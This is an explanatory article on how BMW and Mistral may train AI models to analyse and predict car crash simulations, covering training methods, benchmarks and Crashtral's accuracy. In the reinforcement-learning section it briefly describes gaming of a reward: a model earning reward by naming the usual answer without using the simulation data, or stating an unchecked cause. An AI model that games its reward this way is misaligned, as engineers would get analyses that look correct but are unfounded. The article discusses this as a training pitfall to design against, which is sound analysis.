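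Robotics is much further from crash simulation. *BMW Speed*, part of BMW Group's report for 2025, describes a trial of a humanoid robot called AEON at the Leipzig plant, where such robots are meant to take over monotonous and physically demanding work. They have to process camera images and control their own movements, and crash data is of little use for learning either. BMW could carry over its experience of preparing company data and training a model on it, more than the crash model itself.

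BMW is also building a system of several AI agents for the early stages of car design. A supervisor agent divides up a task, such as adapting a centre console for an off-road vehicle, and specialised agents work on the parts with their own models and tools. A crash analysis model could be added as another specialist, but BMW does not mention Mistral or crash simulation in its description of the agents.

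### What BMW says about engineers' work

BMW promises that its crash "copilot" will not replace engineers, and it describes its design agents similarly. The agents handle preparation, analysis and simulations, while people define the car's important features, set the agents' limits, evaluate the results and keep overall responsibility.

Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, has put more emphasis on needing fewer people. In a 2025 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he predicted that only "1,000 people will work on a new car", according to Carscoops' *BMW Is Cranking Out Cars “Like Pretzels”*. osna.fm's *BMW Accelerates Development with AI* describes the 1,000 as an average that BMW is aiming for. Post said that BMW had needed "significantly more manpower in the past", but the reports of the interview give no earlier figure.

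Post made his remarks about manpower the year before the Mistral partnership became public. He singled out coding and software development, where he said AI had cut some tasks from a day to minutes. Carscoops' *Your Next BMW Will Be Safer* repeated the remarks in its coverage of the deal, under the heading "Reducing Manpower Needs", where a reader could easily take them as a comment on crash engineers.

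His remarks are still relevant to crash engineers. Post also said that faster software work speeds up development as a whole, and a target of 1,000 people per car presumably includes those who work on safety. BMW's two messages are compatible, because AI can fall well short of replacing any one engineer and still allow a smaller team to do the same work. BMW's texts on the crash project contain no staffing figures, so it is unclear from them whether BMW would use the time saved to reduce teams or to do more thorough analysis.

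In the same interview, Post also said BMW can train AI systems to preserve much of the know-how that is lost when experienced engineers leave. This point applies more directly to an analysis model. In the footwell example, the most valuable help might come from a colleague who remembers a similar bend in a car from ten years ago. A model could provide some of that help if the archive contains the colleague's conclusions from the time as well as the simulation.

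## How a model can be trained to reason about simulation results

To answer questions about a crash simulation, a model has to take in the results and learn what they mean. BMW and Mistral have not explained how their model will do either. Several methods exist, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how well they work.

### What counts as a Large Industry Model

BMW defines a Large Industry Model (LIM) as a model that learns from engineering and simulation data and contains the resulting expertise. BMW Group adds that LIMs have "capabilities that extend far beyond those of regular AIs", but offers no test for this. The definition sets no minimum size, despite the word "large", and doesn't require the model to use language.

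Mistral describes the same work as "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data", and the distinctive part of that phrase is "on engineering data". On the day of the announcement, Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in Paris that all the company's models were now "natively multimodal" and that reasoning would be built into all of them too (VentureBeat, 2026).

Three other kinds of system are easy to confuse with a LIM:

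| System | Data that shaped its parameters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a search tool | Public text and images | Answers based on company files it finds |
| Fine-tuned chatbot | The same, plus company documents or sample conversations | Answers in the company's own terms |
| Surrogate model | Simulation inputs and results | A predicted crash |
| LIM for crash analysis | General data, plus simulation results and engineering knowledge | An explanation of a finished simulation |

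The boundary between LIMs and other models is not sharp. A fine-tuned chatbot becomes a LIM if its training examples include enough simulation results. Crashtral, Mistral's surrogate model, arguably already meets BMW's written definition of a LIM, because it learned from simulations and stores what it learned in its parameters. Only the word "reasoning" and BMW's list of analysis tasks exclude it.

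A general model that searches the archive well is not a LIM under BMW's definition, because the crash knowledge stays in the files. This holds even if an engineer asks why a rail bent and the model finds four similar cases from earlier cars and gives the correct explanation. One way to tell the difference is to disconnect the archive and give the model a single new result. A LIM should still recognise the bend, while the general model would have to rely on what it learned from public sources.

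Instructions in a prompt may improve a model's answers, but they don't change its parameters. For example, one prompt in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025), which describes a search system for company documents, tells a model that it is "an expert in automotive crash safety engineering" and forbids it to invent test results.

A model trained to search BMW's archive would not strictly be a LIM either, though it would come closer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), training a small model to search raised its average share of exactly correct answers from 9 per cent to between 27 and 31 per cent. Six of the seven test sets were not used in the training, so the model had probably learned mostly how to search. If BMW trained a model this way on its archive, the data would shape the model's parameters, but the parameters might contain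 very little about crashes.

### Why the raw results do not fit

A language model takes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. A coordinate like 1042.37 might take five of them. For a mesh of 10 million nodes with three coordinates each, the positions at one moment come to

10,000,000 × 3 × 5 = 150 million tokens.

Large models commonly accept up to about a million tokens at a time, so a single moment of a crash simulation, written as text, would be 150 times too long. *Large Language Models* (2025), a study of numerical data in fundamental physics, calls writing such data as text "hugely inefficient" for the same reason.

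Few of those numbers matter for any particular question. The practical problem is to reduce them without losing the ones that do.

### Text, tables and curves

The simplest solution is to have ordinary software calculate some key quantities and write them out as text. The public Yaris model has 919 parts. A table of the energy each part has absorbed at 15 moments contains 13,785 values, or roughly 70,000 tokens, which fits easily in a language model's context window. An acceleration curve reduced to 200 points takes about a thousand tokens.

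This takes little compute, and the values are exact. But someone has to decide in advance which quantities to include. In the fictional footwell example, the energy table would show that the left rail absorbed 5 kJ less, but not that it had bent near its rear end.

### Rendered images

Engineers look at coloured pictures of the deformed car, and software can produce them automatically from stored results. A multimodal model divides each picture into small patches and converts them into tokens. A picture can show a bend that nobody thought to put in a table, unless outer panels hide it.

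General models have been poor at interpreting pictures of this kind. *PhysFieldBench* (Ma, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 1,160 multiple-choice questions about images of physical quantities, such as the airflow around a car. The simulated images came from scientific and fluid dynamics simulations, not crashes. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 29.3 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a two-option question, that is equivalent to being right about 65 per cent of the time.

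Small vision models trained separately for each task averaged 70.4, so the pictures contained much of the necessary information. The comparison favours the small models because they were trained on similar examples, but it supports BMW's decision to train on its own data. Waiting for better general models may not be enough, since three Gemini models released between December 2025 and May 2026 scored 25.9, 25.7 and 24.7, in order of release.

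Ma and colleagues also examined 162 wrong answers from one of the Gemini models. The most common errors were missing a visual pattern and linking one to the wrong physical cause. A crash model that made the second error might detect the bent rail but attribute it to the wrong part. This evidence is weaker than the scores because another AI model sorted the errors using Gemini's own explanations.

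Models can also struggle to locate a feature in an image, and a crash engineer would need its location as well as its name. *GReFEM* (2026), a study of AI assistance in refining meshes, found that multimodal models could correctly name the feature where stress concentrates and still point to the wrong pixels. Asking them to choose a cell in a grid worked slightly better.

### Engineers' reports as training examples

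Tables and pictures show what happened in a simulation run, but they rarely explain why. Engineers' reports can provide that explanation. A training example would pair a run's tables and pictures with the conclusions an engineer wrote about it, and the model would learn to produce similar conclusions from similar results.

Even if BMW's archive includes such reports, engineers probably write more about unusual runs than routine ones. They may also base their conclusions on physical tests or conversations with colleagues that aren't recorded in the simulation files. Training on those reports would teach the model to state conclusions it cannot derive from the data.

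Another AI model could write some of the missing explanations. Ma and colleagues used one general model to write step-by-step reasoning for their questions, preferring attempts that had reached the correct answer independently. A second model put the reasoning into a standard structure, producing 1,012 training examples. BMW could do the same and check the answers against its stored results, although an explanation can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

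### Tools that query the results

A model can also query the simulation data instead of taking it all in as input. For example, it can request the energy absorbed by the left rail after 30 milliseconds, and ordinary software reads the file and returns the number. The model can then request a picture of the rail or the same value from an earlier run. This gives exact values, and the full data doesn't have to fit within the model's token limit.

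*FEABench* (2025), a test of language models that operate engineering simulation software, argues that the software's numerical precision and built-in checks would let the models solve harder problems reliably. *FeaGPT* (2025) describes a system that plans an analysis from a request in ordinary language and runs a finite element solver. If the request covers many design variants, the system then analyzes the results statistically.

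But the model has to request the right information. If it never requests anything about the rear of the rail, it will not find the bend. *OraclePhys*, a study of structural mechanics discussed below, also points out that the knowledge in a tool is separate from what a model's parameters contain. BMW draws the same distinction in its definition.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) found that access to a solver did not make general models good engineers. Agents designed mechanical parts, and a solver checked whether the designs met the requirements. For products made of several parts, the best score was 15.0 per cent on the first attempt and 39.2 per cent after retries. Designing a part is a different task from analysing a finished simulation, so the results are only a general warning that giving a model tools may not be enough.

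### An encoder for the mesh

The most ambitious option is an encoder, a trained network that compresses the mesh directly into tokens. Crashtral shows that this is possible. It groups neighbouring elements into patches and represents each patch, part, weld and joint as a token. According to Mistral, this reduces millions of nodes to a few thousand tokens.

Crashtral returns movements, stresses and strains, but BMW's engineers would need an answer in words. A developer could connect a mesh encoder to a language model through a small network, then train the combination on questions about meshes. *Large Language Models* describes a similar network that feeds physics data into a small language model, but that system also outputs numbers.

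An encoder could preserve more of the shape of the crash than a table or a few pictures, but it would need the most new training. A first version of BMW's system would more likely combine tables for an overview, pictures for shapes and tools for exact values.

### Continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

Training a general model for this work typically takes up to three stages. In continued pre-training, the model predicts the next token, as in its original training, but on company documents. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. By reducing this error over many documents, the model learns BMW's vocabulary, part names and ways of describing a crash. The petabyte of simulation results is of little direct use at this stage because most of it is not text.

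The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers to questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of those answers matters in *OraclePhys*. They described steel building frames in words and used a finite element solver to calculate how far each storey shifts sideways under a load. They then trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,800 examples each. The training sets contained the same descriptions and differed only in the questions and answers.

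All the training frames had three or four storeys. The researchers then asked the model which storey deformed most in frames with five or six. Random guessing would be right 18 per cent of the time.

| What the training answers contained | Correct storey |
|---|---|
| All storeys ranked by deformation | 86% |
| Only the storey that deformed most | 85% |
| The largest deformation, as a number | 56% |
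| Whether the frame passed or failed | 15% |
| A ranking in random order | 24% |
| No additional training | 25% |

The model trained on pass/fail answers scored low partly because of the answer format, since it had never practised naming storeys. With two worked examples in the prompt, it reached 32 per cent, but the untrained model reached 30 per cent under the same conditions, so it had learned almost nothing from pass/fail answers about where a frame was weak.

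If BMW's archived simulation records contain only peak values or a note that the car passed, they are poor material for teaching a model to find the weak point in a structure. Records that show how each part deformed are much more useful.

The study also supports training a specialised model. On a harder set of frames, the general model Claude Opus 4.8 found the correct storey about half the time. Even with 32 worked examples in its prompt, it was still 30 percentage points behind the much smaller trained model. But a specialised network with no language ability did as well as the trained model, so the main benefit of a language model is that engineers can talk to it.

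The frames in Li and colleagues' study are far simpler than cars. They are linear, so doubling the load doubles the deformation, and the study did not model motion over time. In a crash, metal folds, parts collide and a small change can alter the whole sequence of events, so the results are weak evidence of the accuracy BMW can expect, though they are good evidence about how to write training answers.

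### Reinforcement learning with answers that software can check

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for this kind of training, describes the usual procedure. The model gives several answers to the same question, and a program called a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

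For crash analysis, the stored simulation can serve as the answer key. The question has to be one that software can answer from the files. In the footwell example, the model could receive pictures and tables from both runs, along with a tool for querying them, and this task:

*Which part absorbed less energy in the second run, and by how much? At which saved moment does its shape first differ by more than 5 mm between the runs?*

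The verifier calculates the answers from the stored results: the left rail, 5 kJ and 30 milliseconds. Suppose it awards 0.4 for the correct part, 0.3 for an energy figure within 0.5 kJ and 0.3 for the correct moment. The model tries four times:

| Attempt | Part | Energy | Moment | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left rail | 5.1 kJ | 30 ms | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| B | Left rail | 4.8 kJ | 50 ms | 0.7 | +0.2 |
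| C | Subframe | 3 kJ | 30 ms | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| D | Footwell panels | 2 kJ | 60 ms | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5. Training makes attempts A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to the last column. If all four attempts had scored zero, every value in that column would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. One reason to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning is so that it gets at least some answers right.

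A model can also earn the reward without using the simulation results. For example, if the left rail is the correct answer in most training tasks, the model may learn to name it by default. The developers would need to vary the correct answers and test the model on vehicles kept out of training.

The verifier does not check the cause either. Attempt A gets full marks even if the model adds that a thinner panel was responsible, when the real cause was the plate's new position. Running another simulation for every proposed cause could take up to 9,000 core-hours each time. Using pairs of old runs in which engineers changed only one thing would take less computation. The model is given the first run and the change, then predicts what will get worse, and the verifier compares its answer with the second run.

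Models need training on questions that describe a change to a design. Li and colleagues' model was about 15 percentage points less accurate when it received the original frame and an instruction, such as adding a brace, than when it received a full description of the altered frame. Training on such instructions closed the gap.

### How far the training carries over

A model for BMW would be most useful if it could handle new cars and new questions, and the evidence that training can achieve this is mixed. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 18 of their 24 tasks and kept the other six for testing. Fine-tuning on final answers alone raised its score on the training tasks from −8.1 to 58.2, but it scored only 16.2 on the other six. A version trained on written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning scored lower on the training tasks, at 45.4, but reached 33.3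 on the other six. Reinforcement learning accounted for 11 of those 33.3 points.

Li and colleagues found much less difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the same number of steps and a suitable step size, the two methods came within 3 percentage points of each other on new frames. With larger steps, reinforcement learning made the model worse. The results may differ because Li and colleagues tested larger structures but mostly kept the same type of question, whereas Ma and colleagues changed the task itself. For BMW, fine-tuning may be enough for a fixed list of checks, while reinforcement learning looks more promising for questions nobody has anticipated.

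Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model learns the physics. *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on beam problems, with a reward only for correct answers. The model's rate of correct first answers rose by 66.7 per cent. It could handle additional loads but failed when the supports moved, even though the same equations apply. Further training made it less robust while its rewards stayed high. A crash model could similarly do well on variants of cars in the archive and fail on a car with a new body structure.

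### BMW's "technical environments"

BMW said in its May release that LIMs need "technical environments" in which AI systems can learn directly from the company's development processes. In reinforcement learning, an environment is the software that sets a task, carries out the model's actions and returns a score. BMW may therefore mean a system in which the model practises on old simulations, uses engineers' tools to request data and receives a reward when its answer matches the stored result.

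BMW has not confirmed that interpretation. "Technical environment" could also mean ordinary computing infrastructure that gives a model secure access to files and software. The release came from the communications team for BMW's IT department, which could easily use the phrase that way. The words "learn directly" fit reinforcement learning slightly better, but they are too vague to be conclusive.

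### What Mistral's Forge offers

In March 2026, Mistral launched Forge, a platform for much of this training. It lets organisations train models on their own data, which they can keep on their own computers. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* lists internal documents, program code, structured data and operational records as possible training material.

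Forge covers all three training stages and can generate artificial examples of rare situations. It also offers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a model with less compute by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a much smaller set of new ones. Li and colleagues used LoRA in their work on building frames. Forge includes tests that detect when a new version of a model performs worse than the last, which would be important if engineers relied on the model every day.

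Mistral's *Forge* product page describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgements of the answers. Engineers could use this method to teach a model what a helpful explanation looks like, but it would take far more of their time than automatic checking.

Forge probably supports automatic checks as well. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said the company had helped a hedge fund develop its own benchmarks and then used reinforcement learning to improve a model's results on them, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. A set of crash questions with stored answers could serve as such a benchmark. Salamanca also argued that connecting a general model to company tools cannot solve some customers' problems and that even agents need additional training. Mistral sells that training,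 so her view is not neutral, but the results from Li and colleagues are consistent with it.

The product page lists support for text, images and audio, which would be enough for tables, pictures and written reports, but it doesn't list meshes. Mistral plans to let customers fine-tune Crashtral through Forge after it releases the model's parameters in January 2027, so Forge will evidently have to handle meshes in some form.

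### What the companies have confirmed

Beyond Mistral's general description of the models, the companies have confirmed only that they are using simulation data. Neither has said whether the model will receive tables, pictures or meshes, whether the training data includes engineers' reports, or which of the three training stages they are using. Tarmac Life's unconfirmed account of "Crash Intelligence" mentions a retrieval tool, which would be consistent with a model that uses tools.

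In October, Mistral and NVIDIA said they would develop benchmarks for agents that use engineering tools, with technically correct results as one criterion. Such benchmarks would suit reinforcement learning well, but the announcement does not mention BMW.

Forge is an obvious candidate for the BMW project because it was already on sale when the partnership became public. However, neither company's May announcement mentions it, and the Forge page does not list BMW as a customer.

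## How a model can be trained to predict a crash

A surrogate model takes the undeformed mesh, the properties of each part, the impact speed and a time during the crash, and predicts the car's shape at that time. It learns from solver results and does not add up forces or advance in microsecond steps. The best-documented surrogate for whole vehicles is Mistral's Crashtral. Its predictions are typically off by about 7 mm for a vehicle in its training data, but were off by more than 10 cm for a pickup that was not in that data.

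### Training against the solver's result

Each training example pairs a design with the crash that the solver computed for it. The model predicts where every node will be, and the training program measures how far each prediction lies from the solver's answer. If x_i is the solver's position for node i, x̂_i the predicted position and N the number of nodes, a common formula for the error is

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ |x̂_i − x_i|².

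The sum runs over all nodes, and training repeats the comparison for the saved moments of every run. Suppose a mesh had only three nodes and the model missed them by 2, 4 and 30 mm. The squares are 4, 16 and 900, and their average is about 307. Nearly all of that comes from the 30 mm miss, so training concentrates on large misses. Researchers often report the square root, here 17.5 mm, as the root-mean-square error (RMSE). The plain average of the three misses is only 12 mm, so comparing scores from studies that use different formulas is risky.

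*Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by NVIDIA and General Motors, used squared errors of this kind. The researchers varied the thickness of 33 front-end components in a simplified car body by up to 20 per cent and ran 150 simulations of a frontal crash at 56 km/h. Their best model predicted displacements in the driver's and passenger's footwells that closely matched the solver's throughout the crash. Its velocities were less accurate, and its accelerations were less accurate still.

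The researchers suspect the cause is the error formula, which counts only displacement. A short calculation supports this. If a predicted position wobbles by 1 mm around the correct value once every 10 milliseconds, that alone produces accelerations of up to 40 g, about twice the average deceleration of a car in a frontal crash at this speed. A prediction can therefore look perfect in a picture but be useless for judging how hard the crash would be on the occupants.

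### Predicting a moment directly or step by step

Nabian and colleagues also compared ways of handling time. A model can predict each saved moment from the one before, much as a solver does. If it trains only on the solver's correct states, it doesn't learn to handle inputs that contain its own errors. In use, it starts each step from its previous prediction, so small errors build up. The errors were noticeably smaller when the researchers had a model work from its own predictions during training.

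A model can instead skip the intermediate moments and predict the car at, say, 60 milliseconds directly from the undeformed mesh. In Nabian and colleagues' tests, this was about as accurate as step-by-step prediction with the improved training, and its errors varied less. Crashtral also predicts each moment directly.

Training took about ten days in both cases, with 8,000 passes through the data at about 110 seconds each on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The solver took about 10 minutes per simulation on General Motors' computing cluster, so it could have run all 150 one after another in 25 hours. A surrogate for such a simple model saves time only if engineers use it for well over a thousand new designs. It is much more worthwhile for a detailed car model that takes a solver a day to simulate.

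### Why crashes are harder than airflow

Mistral gained much of its expertise in surrogates by acquiring Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up, in May 2026. Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists seven of Emmi's publications, most on the flow of air or other fluids and none on crashes. One describes a model for aerodynamics that handles 140 million cells on a single graphics processor. A method that works for airflow may not work for crashes, for several reasons.

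Aerodynamics engineers mostly want averages over time, such as the drag on a car. These usually change smoothly when a designer makes a small change to the body, even though the airflow is turbulent and nobody can predict every swirl. A crash happens once, so it has no average over time. The engineer wants to know the shape of the metal, which depends on the order in which the parts folded and collided.

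Contact makes that order hard to predict. Two parts exert no contact force on each other until the gap between them closes, and then the force can rise from zero within microseconds. A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether the engine hits the panel behind it, and nothing in the undeformed mesh marks those two parts as neighbours.

Buckling adds a different problem, because a tiny difference can decide which way the metal folds. Suppose that in a set of almost identical simulations, the middle of a rail ends up 50 mm to the left half the time and 50 mm to the right the other half. A model that always predicts "left" is right in half the cases and 100 mm out in the rest, so its average squared error is 5,000. A model that predicts a straight rail is always 50 mm out, so its average squared error is 2,500. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting a straight rail,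 which never occurs in the simulations. More examples won't fix this unless the model's input includes whatever decides the direction.

*Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026) explains that buckling, folding, contact and fracture can each change what happens elsewhere in the vehicle. A model that mispredicts one rail at 20 milliseconds can therefore put the whole engine bay in the wrong place at 60 milliseconds.

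Training a model on airflow first does not seem to reliably improve its crash predictions. *SimpFlow* (2026) describes a model trained first on simplified fluid physics and then to predict the highest stress in a crashed car. With 20 crash examples, its error was 13 per cent lower than that of a model trained from scratch. With 40 examples it was 22 per cent higher, with 60 it was 8 per cent higher, and with 80 there was almost no difference. Each comparison used a single random starting point, so chance may explain some of the variation.

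In May, Mistral (2026) wrote that the same class of model transfers from cars to turbines or chips after retraining or fine-tuning on the relevant physics. This claim is more about the models' design than what they have already learned. Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering, was more cautious in December, when he warned that it may be difficult to use one model for problems across many fields of engineering, according to Dotson.

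### Crashtral's 55,049 simulations

Crashtral's data comes from ten public vehicle models. Their sources are the US road safety agency NHTSA and the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis, a research centre at George Mason University. The fullest account of the data is by Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*. It comprises 55,049 full-vehicle simulations, which took the open-source solver OpenRadioss about 12 million core-hours to compute. The average cost was therefore

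12,000,000 / 55,049 ≈ 218 core-hours per run.

That figure, about 220 core-hours, is between the 91 core-hours of the public Yaris model and the 298 of the Silverado. BMW's most detailed runs take about 9,000 core-hours, 41 times as many. BMW could compute about 1,300 of these detailed runs in the computing time needed for Crashtral's entire dataset.

Mistral pre-trained the model on 39,824 of the simulations, covering eight of the vehicles at an average of nearly 5,000 runs each. The meshes in these simulations had between 0.7 and 2.7 million nodes.

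Every simulated vehicle hits a rigid wall head-on, across its full width, at 56.3 km/h (35 miles per hour). Crashtral accepts the impact speed as an input, but it was trained on only one speed, so it could not learn how a different speed changes the crash. A car at 64 km/h carries 29 per cent more energy, and without further training a prediction for that speed would be little more than a guess. The model does not cover side or rear impacts, though Faisal reports that Mistral plans to add them.

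### From nodes to tokens

Crashtral is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to let each token draw on information from all the others. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so giving each of a million elements its own token would produce a trillion pairs. Mistral's solution is an architecture called Armadillo, which follows the structure of the solver's input file:

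1. It divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements and turns each patch into a token. A million elements become about 10,000 tokens, and the number of pairs falls from a trillion to 100 million.
2. Patches exchange information with one another across the whole vehicle. Each part also has a token of its own, which helps the model represent how entire parts interact.
3. Spot welds, bolts, joints and adhesives get their own tokens, which exchange information with the patches they hold together.
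4. The model then builds up its prediction from coarse to fine. It estimates how each part moves as a rigid object, how each patch within it shifts, turns and curves, and finally a small correction for each node.

Armadillo measures distances for the patches along the metal, not through the air. Two layers of sheet steel may be only 2 mm apart but belong to different parts of the load path, and grouping by straight-line distance could easily put them in the same patch.

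The coarse-to-fine order suits crashes because the model can describe most of a car's motion with a few numbers per part, then use the finer steps for the folds. If a node near the base of the windscreen moves 600 mm, for example, the motion of its part might account for 580 mm, the bending of its patch for 17 mm and the final correction for 3 mm. Separate outputs give the stress and plastic strain in each deformable shell element.

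Training memory grows in proportion to mesh size. One H200, a data-centre processor from NVIDIA, can train the medium-sized Crashtral on a mesh of 30 million nodes, and four can handle 60 million. The number of tokens also has to grow with the mesh. O'Shei (2026), in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics*, writes that the architecture compresses twenty million nodes into a few thousand tokens. With at most 128 elements in a patch, a mesh that size would need more than 150,000 tokens, so O'Shei's token count probably applies to the smaller meshes used in pre-training.

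### Accuracy on a familiar vehicle

Mistral compared Armadillo with seven other architectures on simulations of a single pickup. The strongest rival was a design called SMART. The table shows how far the predicted positions were from the solver's, using the figures that Razzaq reports:

| Model size | Crashtral's parameters | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29 million | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm |
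| Medium | 358 million | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm |
| Large | 1.5 billion | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm |

Crashtral's error is 15 to 17 per cent lower at each size. But a model with an average error of 7 mm can still have much larger errors at some nodes. If its predictions were off by 100 mm at 5 per cent of the nodes and by 2 mm at the rest, the average error would be 6.9 mm, and the largest errors might well be in the footwell.

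Mistral's bending test is more informative on this point. Crashtral's bending error was 0.71 degrees, compared with 0.92 for CrashSolver, Elrefaie and colleagues' model, and 2.83 for SMART. SMART came second on position, but its bending error was four times Crashtral's. An engineer who chose a surrogate by position error alone could get one that poorly predicts whether a rail has bent.

The occupant load criterion (OLC), which estimates how hard the crash is on a person in the car, comes out well. Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, gives the errors for 873 pickup crashes:

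| Quantity | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| OLC | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65% | 7.37% |

Crashtral's error on peak deceleration is eight times its error on OLC, probably because of the same weakness that Nabian and colleagues found. OLC depends on the car's speed over tens of milliseconds, so short fluctuations in the prediction largely cancel out, but a single fluctuation can account for most of a peak. A surrogate's prediction of the highest deceleration is therefore much less trustworthy than its prediction of OLC.

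In a different test, on 128 crashes kept out of training, the predicted OLC was off by an average of 0.56 g. For a crash with an OLC of 24 g, that is an error of 2.3 per cent, about three times the error on the pickup. The 128 crashes may cover all eight vehicles, which would make them harder to predict.

In the same test, Crashtral's predictions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in OLC (R² = 0.96). If the test mixes vehicles, though, much of that variation comes from differences between vehicles such as a small car and a pickup. Engineers more often compare two versions of the same car, whose OLC may well differ by less than 0.56 g.

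### What larger models and more vehicles add

Mistral set out to test whether crash models improve with scale as language models do. In language models, researchers have found scaling laws, under which the error falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the model or its training data grows by a given factor. The three position errors for the pickup fit such a law quite well. With N for the number of parameters, they follow roughly

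error ∝ N^(−0.023),

so a model with ten times as many parameters makes an error about 5 per cent smaller. Three points are too few to establish a law, and the gain is modest. The smallest Crashtral, with 29 million parameters, also beats the largest SMART. In this test, then, the design of the model mattered more than its size.

Model size appears to matter more when one model has to cover many vehicles. Mistral compared a single Crashtral trained on all eight vehicles with eight specialists, each trained on one. O'Shei reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter version outperformed the specialists with the same computing budget. Razzaq adds that this result depends on scale, which suggests that smaller versions have too little capacity to benefit from the variety of vehicles.

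This comparison is the best evidence that a model can learn something general about crashes. If a small saloon and a pickup had nothing useful in common, training one model on both would only use up its capacity, and the specialist models would perform better. But all eight vehicles were in the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would predict crashes for a new vehicle.

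### New vehicles and finer meshes

Mistral also tested Crashtral on a pickup that was not in its pre-training data. The error was 106.2 mm before fine-tuning and fell to 16.9 mm after fine-tuning on 100 simulations of that pickup.

A car that slows evenly from 56 km/h to rest in 80 milliseconds travels about 620 mm, so an error of 106 mm is roughly a sixth of the crush. Much of that error may come from a single mistake, such as making the front of the pickup too soft. The cabin and everything behind it would then travel too far, and every node there would count as wrong even if the cabin kept its shape. The zero-shot prediction may therefore be more useful for judging intrusion than one would expect from the 106 mm error, but engineers could not rely on it without checking it.

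Even after fine-tuning, the error is more than twice the 7.11 mm that Crashtral reached on the pickup in the single-vehicle test. A carmaker that wants millimetre accuracy on a new vehicle would probably need more than 100 runs.

Pre-training reduces the number of runs required. According to Schock, Crashtral reached its target accuracy for an unfamiliar truck with 44 simulations, while the best single-vehicle model needed 108. Running 64 fewer simulations saves about 14,000 core-hours at Crashtral's average of 218 per run, and would save 576,000 at BMW's 9,000 for a detailed run.

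Mistral's figure of 18 times less data comes from adapting the model to a finer mesh. The saving for a new vehicle was smaller, about two and a half times. Faisal reports that the finer mesh was ten times finer than those in pre-training and that the error was about 3 per cent. "Ten times finer" presumably means ten times as many nodes, which would put the mesh close to the 20 million nodes of a production vehicle.

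The saving matters most at this level of detail. According to the rule in the Abaqus manual, a run with ten times as many elements on the same surface takes about 32 times as much computation. An average Crashtral run would then take about 7,000 core-hours, close to BMW's figure. Companies can therefore pre-train on coarse simulations, which need less computation, and keep the detailed ones for the final adaptation.

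### How fast the predictions are

Crashtral needs about 9 seconds on one H200 GPU to predict one moment of a crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes. Engineers usually want to see the whole crash. Predicting a 120-millisecond crash at 5-millisecond intervals would require 24 predictions and take just over three and a half minutes. Mistral's claim of "seconds" therefore holds for a single moment or a smaller mesh. Predicting the whole crash would still be about 500 times faster than a 30-hour simulation on 300 processor cores.

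Brandstetter estimates that carmakers spend about 30 per cent of the time between the first design and production on crash simulation. According to Dotson, he also says that faster simulation could cut development from three years to two. Thirty per cent of three years is just under 11 months, so even eliminating crash simulation would not save a full year, and engineers using Crashtral would still run the solver on the most promising designs. Avoiding late redesigns could provide part of the saving, but Brandstetter's estimate of a full year looks like an upper limit.

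O'Shei also warns that surrogates often fail on designs that differ from those in their narrow training set, and that the real test will be unusual crumple zones and new composite materials. Engineers have the least experience with such designs and would most like quick predictions for them.

### Other crash surrogates

CrashSolver, which Elrefaie and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from a similar idea to Armadillo. It sorts the car's parts into named groups such as bumper, rails and cabin floor, processes each group separately, and then passes information between groups that touch. The researchers trained it separately on three vehicles, with impact speeds from 50 to 64 km/h and thicknesses that varied by up to 10 per cent. The scores are root-mean-square errors on crashes kept out of training:

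| Vehicle | Runs used for training | CrashSolver | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | about 400 | 21.77 mm | 21.77 mm |
| Dodge Neon | about 200 | 32.8 mm | 33.9 mm |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 56 | 61.5 mm | 79.2 mm |

Elrefaie and colleagues conclude that their design helps most on large, complex vehicles. But the Silverado also had by far the fewest training runs, so the design may instead help most when there is little training data, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

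CrashSolver's 61.5 mm for a pickup is not directly comparable with Crashtral's 7.11 mm. The fastest Silverado crashes involve 64 per cent more energy than the slowest, while Crashtral's all have the same speed. Mistral also had far more data. Its test set alone, with 873 pickup crashes, is more than ten times the size of the entire Silverado dataset. When Mistral compared the architectures on the same task, CrashSolver was much closer to Crashtral on bending than SMART was. Each team's design came first in its own tests, which is common in this field and a good reason to wait for outsiders to repeat them.

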